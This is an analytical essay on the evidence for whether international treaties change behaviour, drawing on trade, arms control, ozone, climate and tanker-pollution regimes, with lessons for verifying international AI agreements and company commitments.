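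They object on statistical grounds that von Stein had to assume how the hidden influences are distributed, since nobody can observe them, and that her answer depends heavily on that assumption. They also argue that her estimator is inconsistent, meaning it would not settle on the true value even with unlimited data. In their view, selection bias explains little of the difference between her result and the original one. They then used matching, which compares each government that accepted the commitment with others that had looked about equally likely to accept it, and still found that the commitment reduced restrictions.

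Matching has the same weakness as the original regression, because it can pair governments only on measured traits. The correction for unmeasured traits relies on assumptions that nobody can check. All three papers are consistent with governments restricting payments less after accepting Article VIII, but how much of this the promise caused is uncertain and could be small. This is discouraging for AI governance, because Article VIII was an unusually good case to study. The promise was the same for everyone, the IMF recorded violations every year, and the data covered many countries.

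### What 224 studies of treaties found

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Of these, 82 studies, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools separate results into an overall estimate.

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. They grouped the results into six fields. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

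Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise what the results show about treaty design. Most of the patterns have another possible explanation:

| Design choice | Finding | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion | The only modifiable feature that seemed to help outside trade and finance | States that accept penalties may already intend to comply |
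| Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency | No link to greater effects | States may accept only mild versions |
| Small negotiating forums | Larger effects, though the evidence is only suggestive | Small groups may have more in common |
| Effects measured from signing, not ratification | Larger effects | Governments may sign when they are already changing course |

Poirier and Hoffman interpret the larger effects at signing as evidence that negotiations change how governments think. But a government that has just decided to reform is also likely to sign, which is the same selection effect that von Stein suspected in the IMF data. Selection may also affect the finding on penalties. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that democratic leaders are less willing to join strict environmental treaties because they expect that breaking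 one would hurt them politically at home. Strict and lenient treaties may therefore have different kinds of members, and a comparison of their results would partly reflect that difference.

The boundary between penalties and publicity is also unclear. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan that the researchers published before the review, lists "naming and shaming" alongside fines as a form of enforcement. Poirier and Hoffman's summary gives only sanctions and expulsion as examples, and lists transparency separately. The result for penalties may therefore not apply to AI agreements that would rely on bad publicity to punish a company.

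The overall conclusion has other weaknesses. A Z-statistic rises with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect. If two treaties change behaviour equally but one has four times as many observations, its Z-statistic will be about twice as large. Data on trade are unusually plentiful, which could make trade treaties look more effective than they are. The 53 treaties are also a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 that exist, and researchers chose them partly because data were available. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may seem ineffective only because nobody has studied them rigorously enough.

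Some results are hard to accept as effects of a treaty. GATT had two of the largest intended effects on social and civil liberties, through less child labour and easier migration. But countries that were opening up and growing richer may have sent fewer children to work anyway. The treaty with the most harmful apparent effects was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. But nearly every state has ratified that convention, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members. Hoffman and colleagues rated only two of the 82 studies as being at serious risk of bias, which seems generous given how little researchers agreed about Article VIII, where the data were much better.

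The success of trade treaties doesn't seem to depend on written penalties. In Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, Poirier said that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses, probably because trading partners can punish each other anyway by withdrawing market access. *Friendship and Trade Agreements*, a draft paper by Stiller, Milewicz and Snidal (2025), notes that governments resolve very few disputes through the increasingly elaborate procedures in regional and bilateral trade agreements. These procedures might still encourage private settlements, so their rare use doesn't prove that they are unnecessary.

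If a member breaks a promise to run AI safety tests, the others have no benefits to withdraw in response unless the promise is tied to chips or market access. Without such a tie, the promise is closer to a human rights treaty than to a trade agreement. But unlike most human rights violations, reckless AI development could directly harm other members, so they would have more reason to respond.

### Why effective monitoring is hard to accept

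The weak result for transparency may be misleading, because states can refuse the kinds of transparency that would matter most. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rival states seldom agree to build fewer weapons when doing so could save them a great deal of money. They argue that inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance, but what they see may also help a rival plan an attack.

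Suppose an agreement would give each of two states a benefit of 6 units, and inspectors must see 70 per cent of a state's military programme to deter cheating. If full exposure would reduce a state's security by 10 units, 70 per cent exposure reduces it by 7, so neither state signs. Less intrusive inspections could make the benefit exceed the security loss, but they would not deter cheating. Suppose a new technique lets inspectors learn just as much about compliance while exposing half as much of everything else. The security loss falls to 3.5 units, and each state gains 2.5 by signing.

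Coe and Vaynman test this theory against three rivalries: the confrontation over Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, great-power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these account for almost 40 per cent of global arming over the past two centuries, but three cases cannot show how often other obstacles, such as an expected shift in the balance of power, prevented an agreement.

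The theory implies another selection effect. If states reject inspections that would expose too much, the treaties available for study will mostly provide for inspections that members found harmless. A meta-analysis of those treaties can show that mild transparency achieves little, but it cannot show what stronger monitoring would achieve.

For AI, the trade-off depends on what an inspector has to see. Someone who checks a training run on site may learn where the data centre is vulnerable, which would help a state that wanted to sabotage it, or pick up methods that a competitor could copy. The chips that Aarne and Petrie propose are meant to prove that they had followed a rule without revealing other secrets. If they worked, they would loosen the constraint that Coe and Vaynman describe, though a state would still have to trust that the chips revealed nothing else.

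### What a study of AI commitments would need

A comparable study would begin with a list of commitments that records each one's original wording, date and required conduct. The list would have to include promises that companies later dropped or rewrote. Otherwise, a company could keep a perfect record by weakening each promise shortly before breaking it. Published scores of how well AI companies keep their promises would also need a measure of depth, such as how long each company tested its models before it promised a minimum testing time.

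The study would also need rule changes with known dates, preferably ones the companies did not choose. A company that promises longer testing just after a serious incident might have tested for longer even without the promise. A law that takes effect on a fixed date for every developer above a certain size would be more informative, because a researcher could compare companies just above the cutoff with those just below it. But the largest developers might all be well above the cutoff, leaving no similar companies to compare them with.

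Finding a comparison group is the hardest part, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose three of six sign an agreement, and all three then lengthen their testing by more than any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so this pattern would occur by chance one time in 20. With six signatories out of twelve, the chance would fall to one in 924. Counting each company's promises separately would produce more data points, but they would not be independent, because the same managers made them.

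Companies outside the agreement may also respond to it. Suppose members take four weeks longer over each release, and outsiders release three weeks sooner to win customers. A simple comparison of the two groups would show a difference of seven weeks, although the members slowed by only four and their delay shifted some business to less cautious companies. A researcher would therefore need each company's release times from before the agreement to see how much each group had changed.

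## Case histories from arms control

Arms control has produced too few agreements to study with the statistical methods researchers have used on trade and human rights treaties. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) call arms control the exception when states compete to build weapons. But some cases can be compared in pairs, because the same governments accepted one limit and refused another, or were bound by two treaties with different rules.

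In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also act as spies. The talks failed. Later that year the two governments banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance. The rivals and their leaders were the same in both cases, so the ease of detecting violations probably explains much of the difference, though a ban that left underground testing legal also demanded less of both governments.

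### Biological and chemical weapons

Both superpowers signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The BWC does not provide for routine inspections, and a member that suspects another of cheating can only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A government that cheated could keep a weapon its rivals had renounced, with little risk of exposure.

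The Soviet government did this on a huge scale. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an agency that developed biological weapons in nominally civilian institutes. *Biological Weapons*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimates that the whole programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from Biopreparat, revealed in 1989 that the effort was ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but senior Russian officials have denied it since Vladimir Putin came to power.

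Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to build this programme to between 1969 and 1971, before the convention existed. Part of the pressure came from Soviet scientists, who wanted to bring genetic engineering into a field that had fallen behind and promoted it to the leadership as a source of weapons. In the United States, by contrast, President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, more than two years before there was a treaty to comply with. The convention therefore seems to have changed neither superpower's course, and American compliance is a clear example of a selection effect.

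The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, has almost the opposite design. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly inspects declared military and industrial sites, and can carry out a "challenge inspection" when one member suspects another of a violation (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025).

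The CWC also makes staying outside costly. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, and members may send Schedule 1 chemicals, which have little or no peaceful use, only to other members, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and control*. American rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibition on exports and imports of Schedule 2 chemicals*, also bar most trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. A state that stays out therefore loses suppliers and customers for part of its chemical industry. American chemical manufacturers, who expected to lose exports if the United States stayed out, lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, and it did so five days before the convention took effect.

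Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last of them in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Only four states are not members. But compliance has been incomplete. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Britain accused Russia of a 2018 attack in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The trade rules also depend on national laws, and by July 2024 only 70 per cent of members had fully legislated for reporting transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, according to the OPCW (2024).

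Military usefulness partly explains the difference between the two treaties. By the 1990s, masks and suits had made gas much less effective against modern armies, and Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The Cold War had also ended before the CWC opened for signature. But usefulness is partly a matter of opinion, since the two superpowers reached opposite conclusions about biological weapons at about the same time.

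Russia's later conduct is better evidence for the value of inspections, because it shows how one government behaved under both treaties. Russia let foreign inspectors watch it destroy some 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Its military biological institutes, which no inspector had a right to enter, stayed closed to outsiders, as Zilinskas notes. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the chemical stockpile was ageing and dangerous to store, so Russia gave up less by destroying it.

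It is harder to attribute the CWC's wide membership to its trade limits. The BWC has more than 180 members without any such limits, perhaps because joining a treaty without inspectors is so little burden. Nearly every state has joined the CWC even though its obligations are far heavier, and the trade limits may have helped to offset that burden.

Negotiators could not have copied the CWC's inspections into the BWC unchanged. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, but a small culture of bacteria can grow into a weapon, and Daley points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Later talks on a verification system for the BWC broke down partly over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. A treaty's design depends partly on the technology it covers, so comparing the two conventions can't fully separate the effects of design from those of technology.

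### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had only five parties: the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. They agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to keep their fleets in fixed proportions. For every five tons of battleship that Britain and the United States each kept, Japan could have three, and France and Italy about 1.7 each. The treaty required sacrifices because the American and Japanese navies both had large building programmes under way.

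The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but had no inspectors. Battleships have heavy armour and very large guns and take years to build, so foreign intelligence services could see a violation long before the ship was ready to fight. Cheating therefore offered little advantage, because rivals would have had time to build their own ships. The parties broadly kept to the limits on battleships and scrapped many ships to meet them.

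The same navies behaved differently with cruisers, a smaller type of warship. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on their number. The navies competed to build them, often up to the permitted size, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded it. Rivals couldn't check a ship's weight from a distance the way they could count ships. Because the parties and the years were the same for both types of ship, this comparison is unusually strong evidence that the wording of a limit affects what states build. It also shows that a limit can redirect a race without anyone breaking the agreement.

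In 1930 the three largest navies extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. But Japan's military leaders resented their smaller share and wanted to expand in Asia. In December 1934 Japan gave formal notice that it would withdraw, and two years later it was free of the limits. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. The treaty failed because one party came to value unrestricted building more than its rivals' restraint, and better detection could not have prevented this.

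A cap on AI training could have the same problem as the limit on battleships. Daley notes that reasoning models, which use more compute to work through a question before answering, can gain capabilities without a new training run. If an agreement limited only training, developers could put more compute into running their models, as the navies put more steel into cruisers.

### Nuclear weapons and the suppliers' club

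The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets five states keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. A member that defects can gain a powerful deterrent, and it can prepare by building facilities that look peaceful, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

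India exposed a weakness in the bargain in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the treaty. The main exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which coordinates their export rules. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a state outside the five unless it opens all its nuclear facilities to inspection. This combines a chokepoint with a benefit, because a state that wants nuclear power has to accept inspections that would make a weapons programme harder to hide.

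Supporters of the treaty often compare its results with earlier forecasts. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but the usual count today is nine. The gap is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much the treaty achieved. Kennedy had reason to stress the danger because he was arguing for arms control, and many states that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one enough to pay for it.

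The states with the most reason to build a bomb were also the least likely to be bound by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group also weakened the link between treaty membership and access to civilian nuclear technology by making an exception that let India buy it without joining.

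Security guarantees make the treaty's effect harder to isolate. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all relied on American protection, so they had less need for a bomb and more to lose by building one. In the 1970s South Korea and Pakistan both arranged to buy French plants that could have separated plutonium for weapons, and both deals collapsed after American pressure. Washington could also threaten South Korea's alliance with the United States, and South Korea gave up its weapons programme. Pakistan had no comparable guarantee and faced a larger neighbour that had defeated it in 1971 and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Losing the French plant delayed Pakistan but did not stop it. It turned to enriching uranium, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts from many foreign companies.

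Two cases cannot establish how much each measure contributed, and security guarantees are neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to forgo nuclear weapons. Sweden abandoned its weapons programme without a formal ally, while Britain and France built bombs despite belonging to NATO. Still, comparing the two cases suggests that supply controls work best on states that have another reason not to build weapons.

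No one offers AI developers or lagging states anything like a security guarantee. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that technology exchange between American and Chinese firms might make Beijing more content with the status quo. He argues that such rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. Canada's reactor shows the danger of handing over the whole benefit at once, because Canada could not take it back after the test.

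### The rise and collapse of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A side that cheated could threaten nearby countries with weapons that the other side had destroyed. Because the ban was total, any such missile found after the deadline for eliminating them was a violation, so inspectors did not need to count missiles.

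The inspections were among the most intrusive the superpowers had ever accepted. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. They measured radiation, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

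The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty expired in 2001. The treaty had set this end date partly to limit what each side could learn about the other's remaining forces. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. After five years of complaints brought no change, the United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched missile of its own 16 days later.

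The treaty held while inspectors were present and failed after they left, but their departure may not have caused the failure. Relations between Washington and Moscow worsened over the same years, and inspectors at the old declared sites might not have found a new missile. American intelligence detected the suspected violation without inspections, but the United States had no response that could make Russia comply.

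Over time, the treaty's membership also proved too narrow. China, which had never joined, built large numbers of missiles in the banned range. Both remaining parties complained that the treaty barred them from building weapons that other countries could build. An AI agreement between two leading states could fail for the same reason if a third caught up while they held back.

### Telling military from civilian uses

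In 2023, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offered a general explanation for many of these outcomes. They rated almost every modern weapon technology on its distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and its integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to see more if military and civilian uses look alike. They also learn more secrets while they look if the technology is widely used, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described.

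| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits, at first checked by satellite | Warships, aircraft and tanks: limits, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and satellites after 1970: almost no working limits |

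Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the only arms control agreement they found there, and they treat its lack of verification as support for their theory.

Two sets of Cold War talks illustrate the difference. In 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States proposed a missile freeze with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, armies had moved their missiles into underground silos while space agencies kept launching much larger rockets from open pads. American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on missile limits.

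Satellites changed in the opposite direction. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes. In June 1979 the superpowers signed a second agreement on missiles, SALT II, but they made little progress in talks on anti-satellite weapons. The same two governments held both sets of talks that year, so general hostility cannot easily explain why only one succeeded.

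The theory has weaknesses. The dead zone contains only five of the 29 cases, and Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies themselves. Their treatment of the BWC makes the theory hard to disprove, since no treaty and a bad treaty both count as evidence for it. They acknowledge that political relations and the balance of power also matter, and in several cases these factors make it impossible to isolate the effect of technology.

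Both authors place AI firmly in the dead zone. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they argue that military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, and that AI is spreading through both armies and economies. But their forecast goes beyond their data. They excluded technologies that mainly improve other weapons, such as electricity and stealth, because states have gained little from limiting them. They describe AI as this kind of enabling technology, so none of their cases closely resembles it.

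The conclusion also depends on what an agreement limits. A ban on military AI requires inspectors to work out what a system is for. A cap on the size of all training runs would apply whatever the purpose, much as IAEA inspectors check civilian enrichment plants. Inspectors would have less need to tell uses apart, but inspections could still expose secrets. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are large and use a lot of power but may serve both commercial and intelligence work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that a few years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable, while detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to check.

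### Why nuclear comparisons can mislead

Many proposals for an international AI agency take the IAEA as their model. Vaynman and Volpe object that states accepted nuclear inspections only because an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but did not mention any risk to their wider defences. They also saw that inspections would assure Moscow that they were not secretly building a bomb. An inspector who examined the code and training data of a leading AI model might learn far more about both the country's economy and its military.

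AI software is also easy to copy. Every nuclear weapon needs its own uranium or plutonium, so suppliers and inspectors have repeated chances to stop a programme. Once a company has trained a model, anyone who obtains the file can run it on suitable chips. Daley warns that an inspectorate that discovers a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors would have to detect the run during training, which leaves them much less time than they would have to detect a violation at a shipyard or uranium plant.

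Private companies develop most frontier AI, but governments ran the weapons programmes in these cases. A state that signed an AI agreement would have to make its companies, cloud providers and chip manufacturers comply, and each has its own secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the closest precedent, because it opened thousands of private chemical plants to inspection. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the chemical industry pushed to limit those inspections to protect its trade secrets. AI companies would probably do the same, and they might have more influence over the result because their governments depend on them for the technology.

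The pace of change in AI is another difficulty. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. More efficient training methods could let a company stay below a cap on compute and still build a model that the cap was meant to prevent. Negotiators would have to revise the limit regularly, and a member that had gained an advantage could refuse each time.

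The strategic situation may also differ. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side's acceptance that it could not escape the other's retaliation. If the first state to build AGI could gain lasting dominance, the leader would have much less reason to accept a limit. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power and say this is why the United States and China are investing so heavily. Their argument concerns T, the payoff for racing alone. Better inspections would not answer it if the first state to cheat could win before anyone responded.

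Vaynman and Volpe's own proposal draws on the history of missiles instead of the IAEA. Armies put their missiles in silos to protect them from attack, which happened to make them easy to tell from space rockets. Governments could likewise require military AI to run on separate hardware or carry a verifiable digital mark. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that a "cartel" of leading states and companies set these standards and supply advanced military AI only to countries that adopt them, much as the NSG ties nuclear exports to inspections. This could make some AI weapons easier to limit, but it would do little to slow a race between civilian developers, whose most capable models would need neither the hardware nor the mark.

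## Case histories from environmental, shipping and banking agreements

Companies that make refrigerants, run tankers or lend money abroad mostly gain lower costs and more customers when they break a limit, whereas governments that broke arms control treaties wanted a military advantage. Frontier AI developers also compete for customers, so agreements about commercial conduct may be a closer guide to their choices than arms control treaties are. However, AI developers may also hope to gain a permanent lead over their rivals, which refrigerant makers did not.

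### The Montreal Protocol and trade with non-members

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. As the OECD points out, a tonne of CFCs does the same harm wherever it escapes, so every country could free-ride on the others' restraint. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Later amendments required richer members to stop production by 1996 and poorer members by 2010, with a few exceptions.

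The protocol also limited trade with countries that stayed out, under rules set out in *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme. Members had to stop importing the original CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to list products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those from non-members. A non-member was exempt from all these limits if it submitted data and the members agreed that it was complying in full. A country that stayed out to keep its CFCs therefore lost some trade with members.

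Negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of these rules. Duncan Brack, who studied the protocol's effects on trade, reports that some saw them as a way to increase membership, while others thought that was a side-effect and the main aim was to stop CFC manufacturers from moving to countries without limits. Both aims matter for an agreement among AI companies, since a developer could also move its work to a country outside the agreement.

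The Montreal Protocol's trade rules put most pressure on countries that imported CFCs or exported goods containing them. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and cars, joined in 1992 and did not draw on the protocol's fund for poorer members. Trade explains its decision to join better than payments do, though it may also have had diplomatic reasons.

China and India, by contrast, could have withstood the trade limits because they made their own CFCs and had huge domestic markets. Both refused to join on the original terms. In June 1990, as Gallagher recounts, representatives of sixty countries met in London to renegotiate the protocol. They agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay poorer members' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund began with a three-year budget of $160 million, with another $80 million to come if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and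 India in 1992.

Payments create their own commitment problem, because a rich country can promise money and then fail to send it. Duval asks in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal* whether a member that doesn't pay is violating the protocol, and how poorer members could force it to pay. Their best leverage is probably to delay their own phase-out, which would harm everyone.

The structure of the industry also helped. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. These companies had the expertise to develop substitutes, which would sell for more than CFCs, but customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal. Limiting every producer's CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A company in this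 position may have had no more to gain from defecting alone than from joint restraint, so complying with the agreement required little sacrifice.

The Montreal Protocol's own effect is hard to estimate because the United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the protocol, and companies with good substitutes might have made some of the later cuts anyway. But the phase-out probably would not have reached almost every country without the protocol's trade limits or its fund. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

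The Montreal Protocol told members to consider banning trade in products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 members decided that a ban was not feasible, since customs officers could not easily tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if members tried to exclude products that a non-member had designed with a forbidden model.

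### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

Members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed to end nearly all production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018, scientists who measure the gas in remote places announced that its concentration was falling more slowly than expected. The simplest explanation was that emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production.

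Measurements from remote stations show how much of a gas the whole world emits but little about where it comes from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from two stations close to the likely source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Pollution reaches these stations in short bursts when the wind blows from an industrial region. The researchers used weather data and computer models to simulate how plumes travel, then worked out which pattern of emissions best explained the size of the bursts.

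The models pointed to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* estimates that emissions there were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. This explained a large part of the global rise, but not all, and few stations are well placed to detect emissions from other regions.

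The study could not identify which industry was responsible. Journalists and campaigners had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to roughly their pre-2013 level. The fall came soon after the publicity and the crackdown, so exposure probably contributed.

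China was already a member, so the limits on trade with non-members did not deter these manufacturers. Illegal production was also much less concentrated than legal production had been. A few large companies had made CFCs legally, but small plants could make them illegally and sell them to foam makers for less than the substitutes cost.

Scientists discovered the rise in CFC-11 emissions about six years after it began and took another year to trace it. That was fast enough for the ozone layer, which responds over decades, but a developer that trained in secret for six years could be several generations of models ahead. A training run also emits nothing comparable to CFC-11, which leaves a distinctive trace that foreign scientists can measure without permission.

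### The Kyoto Protocol and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for the years 2008 to 2012. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it did not restrict trade with non-members. Such restrictions are common in environmental treaties, according to SPREP's *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), written for Pacific island governments. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and American companies kept their access to members' markets.

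Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with a target of 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions. By 2009 its emissions were about 17 per cent above that level. It could still comply by buying emission credits from other countries, which its government estimated would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. In December 2011 Canada gave notice of its withdrawal, which took effect a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended.

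Under the Kyoto Protocol, a member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. If Canada had exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes, its next limit would have fallen by 130 million. But Canada had not yet accepted a target for that period, and a country that left the protocol faced no penalty. A larger penalty would therefore only have given Canada a stronger reason to leave. Its government also argued that the protocol could not work without the United States and China. Most of Canada's trade was with the United States, so its companies were competing directly with US companies that faced no limit under the protocol.

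All 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, although nine needed credits to do so. This is weak evidence that the protocol changed much, because several were former communist countries whose industries had collapsed after 1990, leaving their emissions far below their targets before the protocol took effect.

Walton Shepherd, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, has proposed that a climate agreement copy the trade clauses of the Montreal Protocol and two other treaties to bring in the United States. But the difference in trade rules alone cannot explain why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto struggled. CFCs were a small part of the economy and had substitutes within a few years, while nearly every business used fossil fuels. Enforcing a ban on trade in CFCs cost members little, but a ban on goods made with fossil fuels would have covered most of world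 trade.

### Two rules for the same oil tankers

In *Regime design matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared two rules for the same tankers, which avoided much of the difficulty of comparing different treaties. The countries, industry and years were the same, and both rules gave owners a strong economic incentive to violate them. Yet owners complied far more often with the rule about equipment than crews did with the rule about discharges.

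Both rules dealt with oil that tankers discharged during routine operation. After a tanker delivers crude oil, some of it sticks to the inside of the tanks. For the journey back, the crew used to fill some tanks with seawater as ballast, which keeps an empty ship stable, and wash others with seawater. They then pumped the oily water into the sea before loading again. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the oil left behind at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tonnes on an average voyage. Tankers discharged a million tonnes or more this way each year, about twice as much as they spilled in accidents.

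The international convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, lets a tanker discharge oil equal to at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity on a voyage without cargo. Mitchell's figures imply an average cargo of about 100,000 tonnes, so the limit is under 7 tonnes, compared with the 400 tonnes a crew might otherwise pump out. The tanker also may not discharge more than 60 litres per mile in the open sea or leave a visible trace of oil within 50 miles of a coast.

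MARPOL also requires large tankers to have equipment that prevents most oily water from forming. Segregated ballast tanks carry only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built between 1980 and 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

Crews widely broke the discharge limits, while by 1991 more than nine in ten large tankers had the equipment required for their age. On cost alone, the discharge rule should have been easier to keep. Careful handling of waste oil could save $17,000 a voyage, because the ship kept oil that it would otherwise have dumped. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Oil companies also supported the discharge rule,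 while most shipping countries opposed the equipment rule.

Part of the explanation is that independent tanker owners usually carried someone else's oil, so their crews did the extra work of handling it carefully while the oil companies got the savings. Mitchell notes that oil companies liked the limit partly because it forced independent owners to save oil.

The chance of punishment was also very small. Aircraft could photograph a slick, but crews could discharge oil at night, and prosecutors had to prove which ship was responsible and how much it had released. Only a ship's flag state, the country where it was registered, could prosecute violations on the open sea. Many flag states earned fees from shipowners and had no polluted beaches of their own.

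The limit on oil discharged over a whole voyage looked easier to check, since a tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil at sea. But only the oil-exporting countries could check this in their ports, and they had little to gain by delaying their customers' ships over pollution that mostly reached other countries' coasts.

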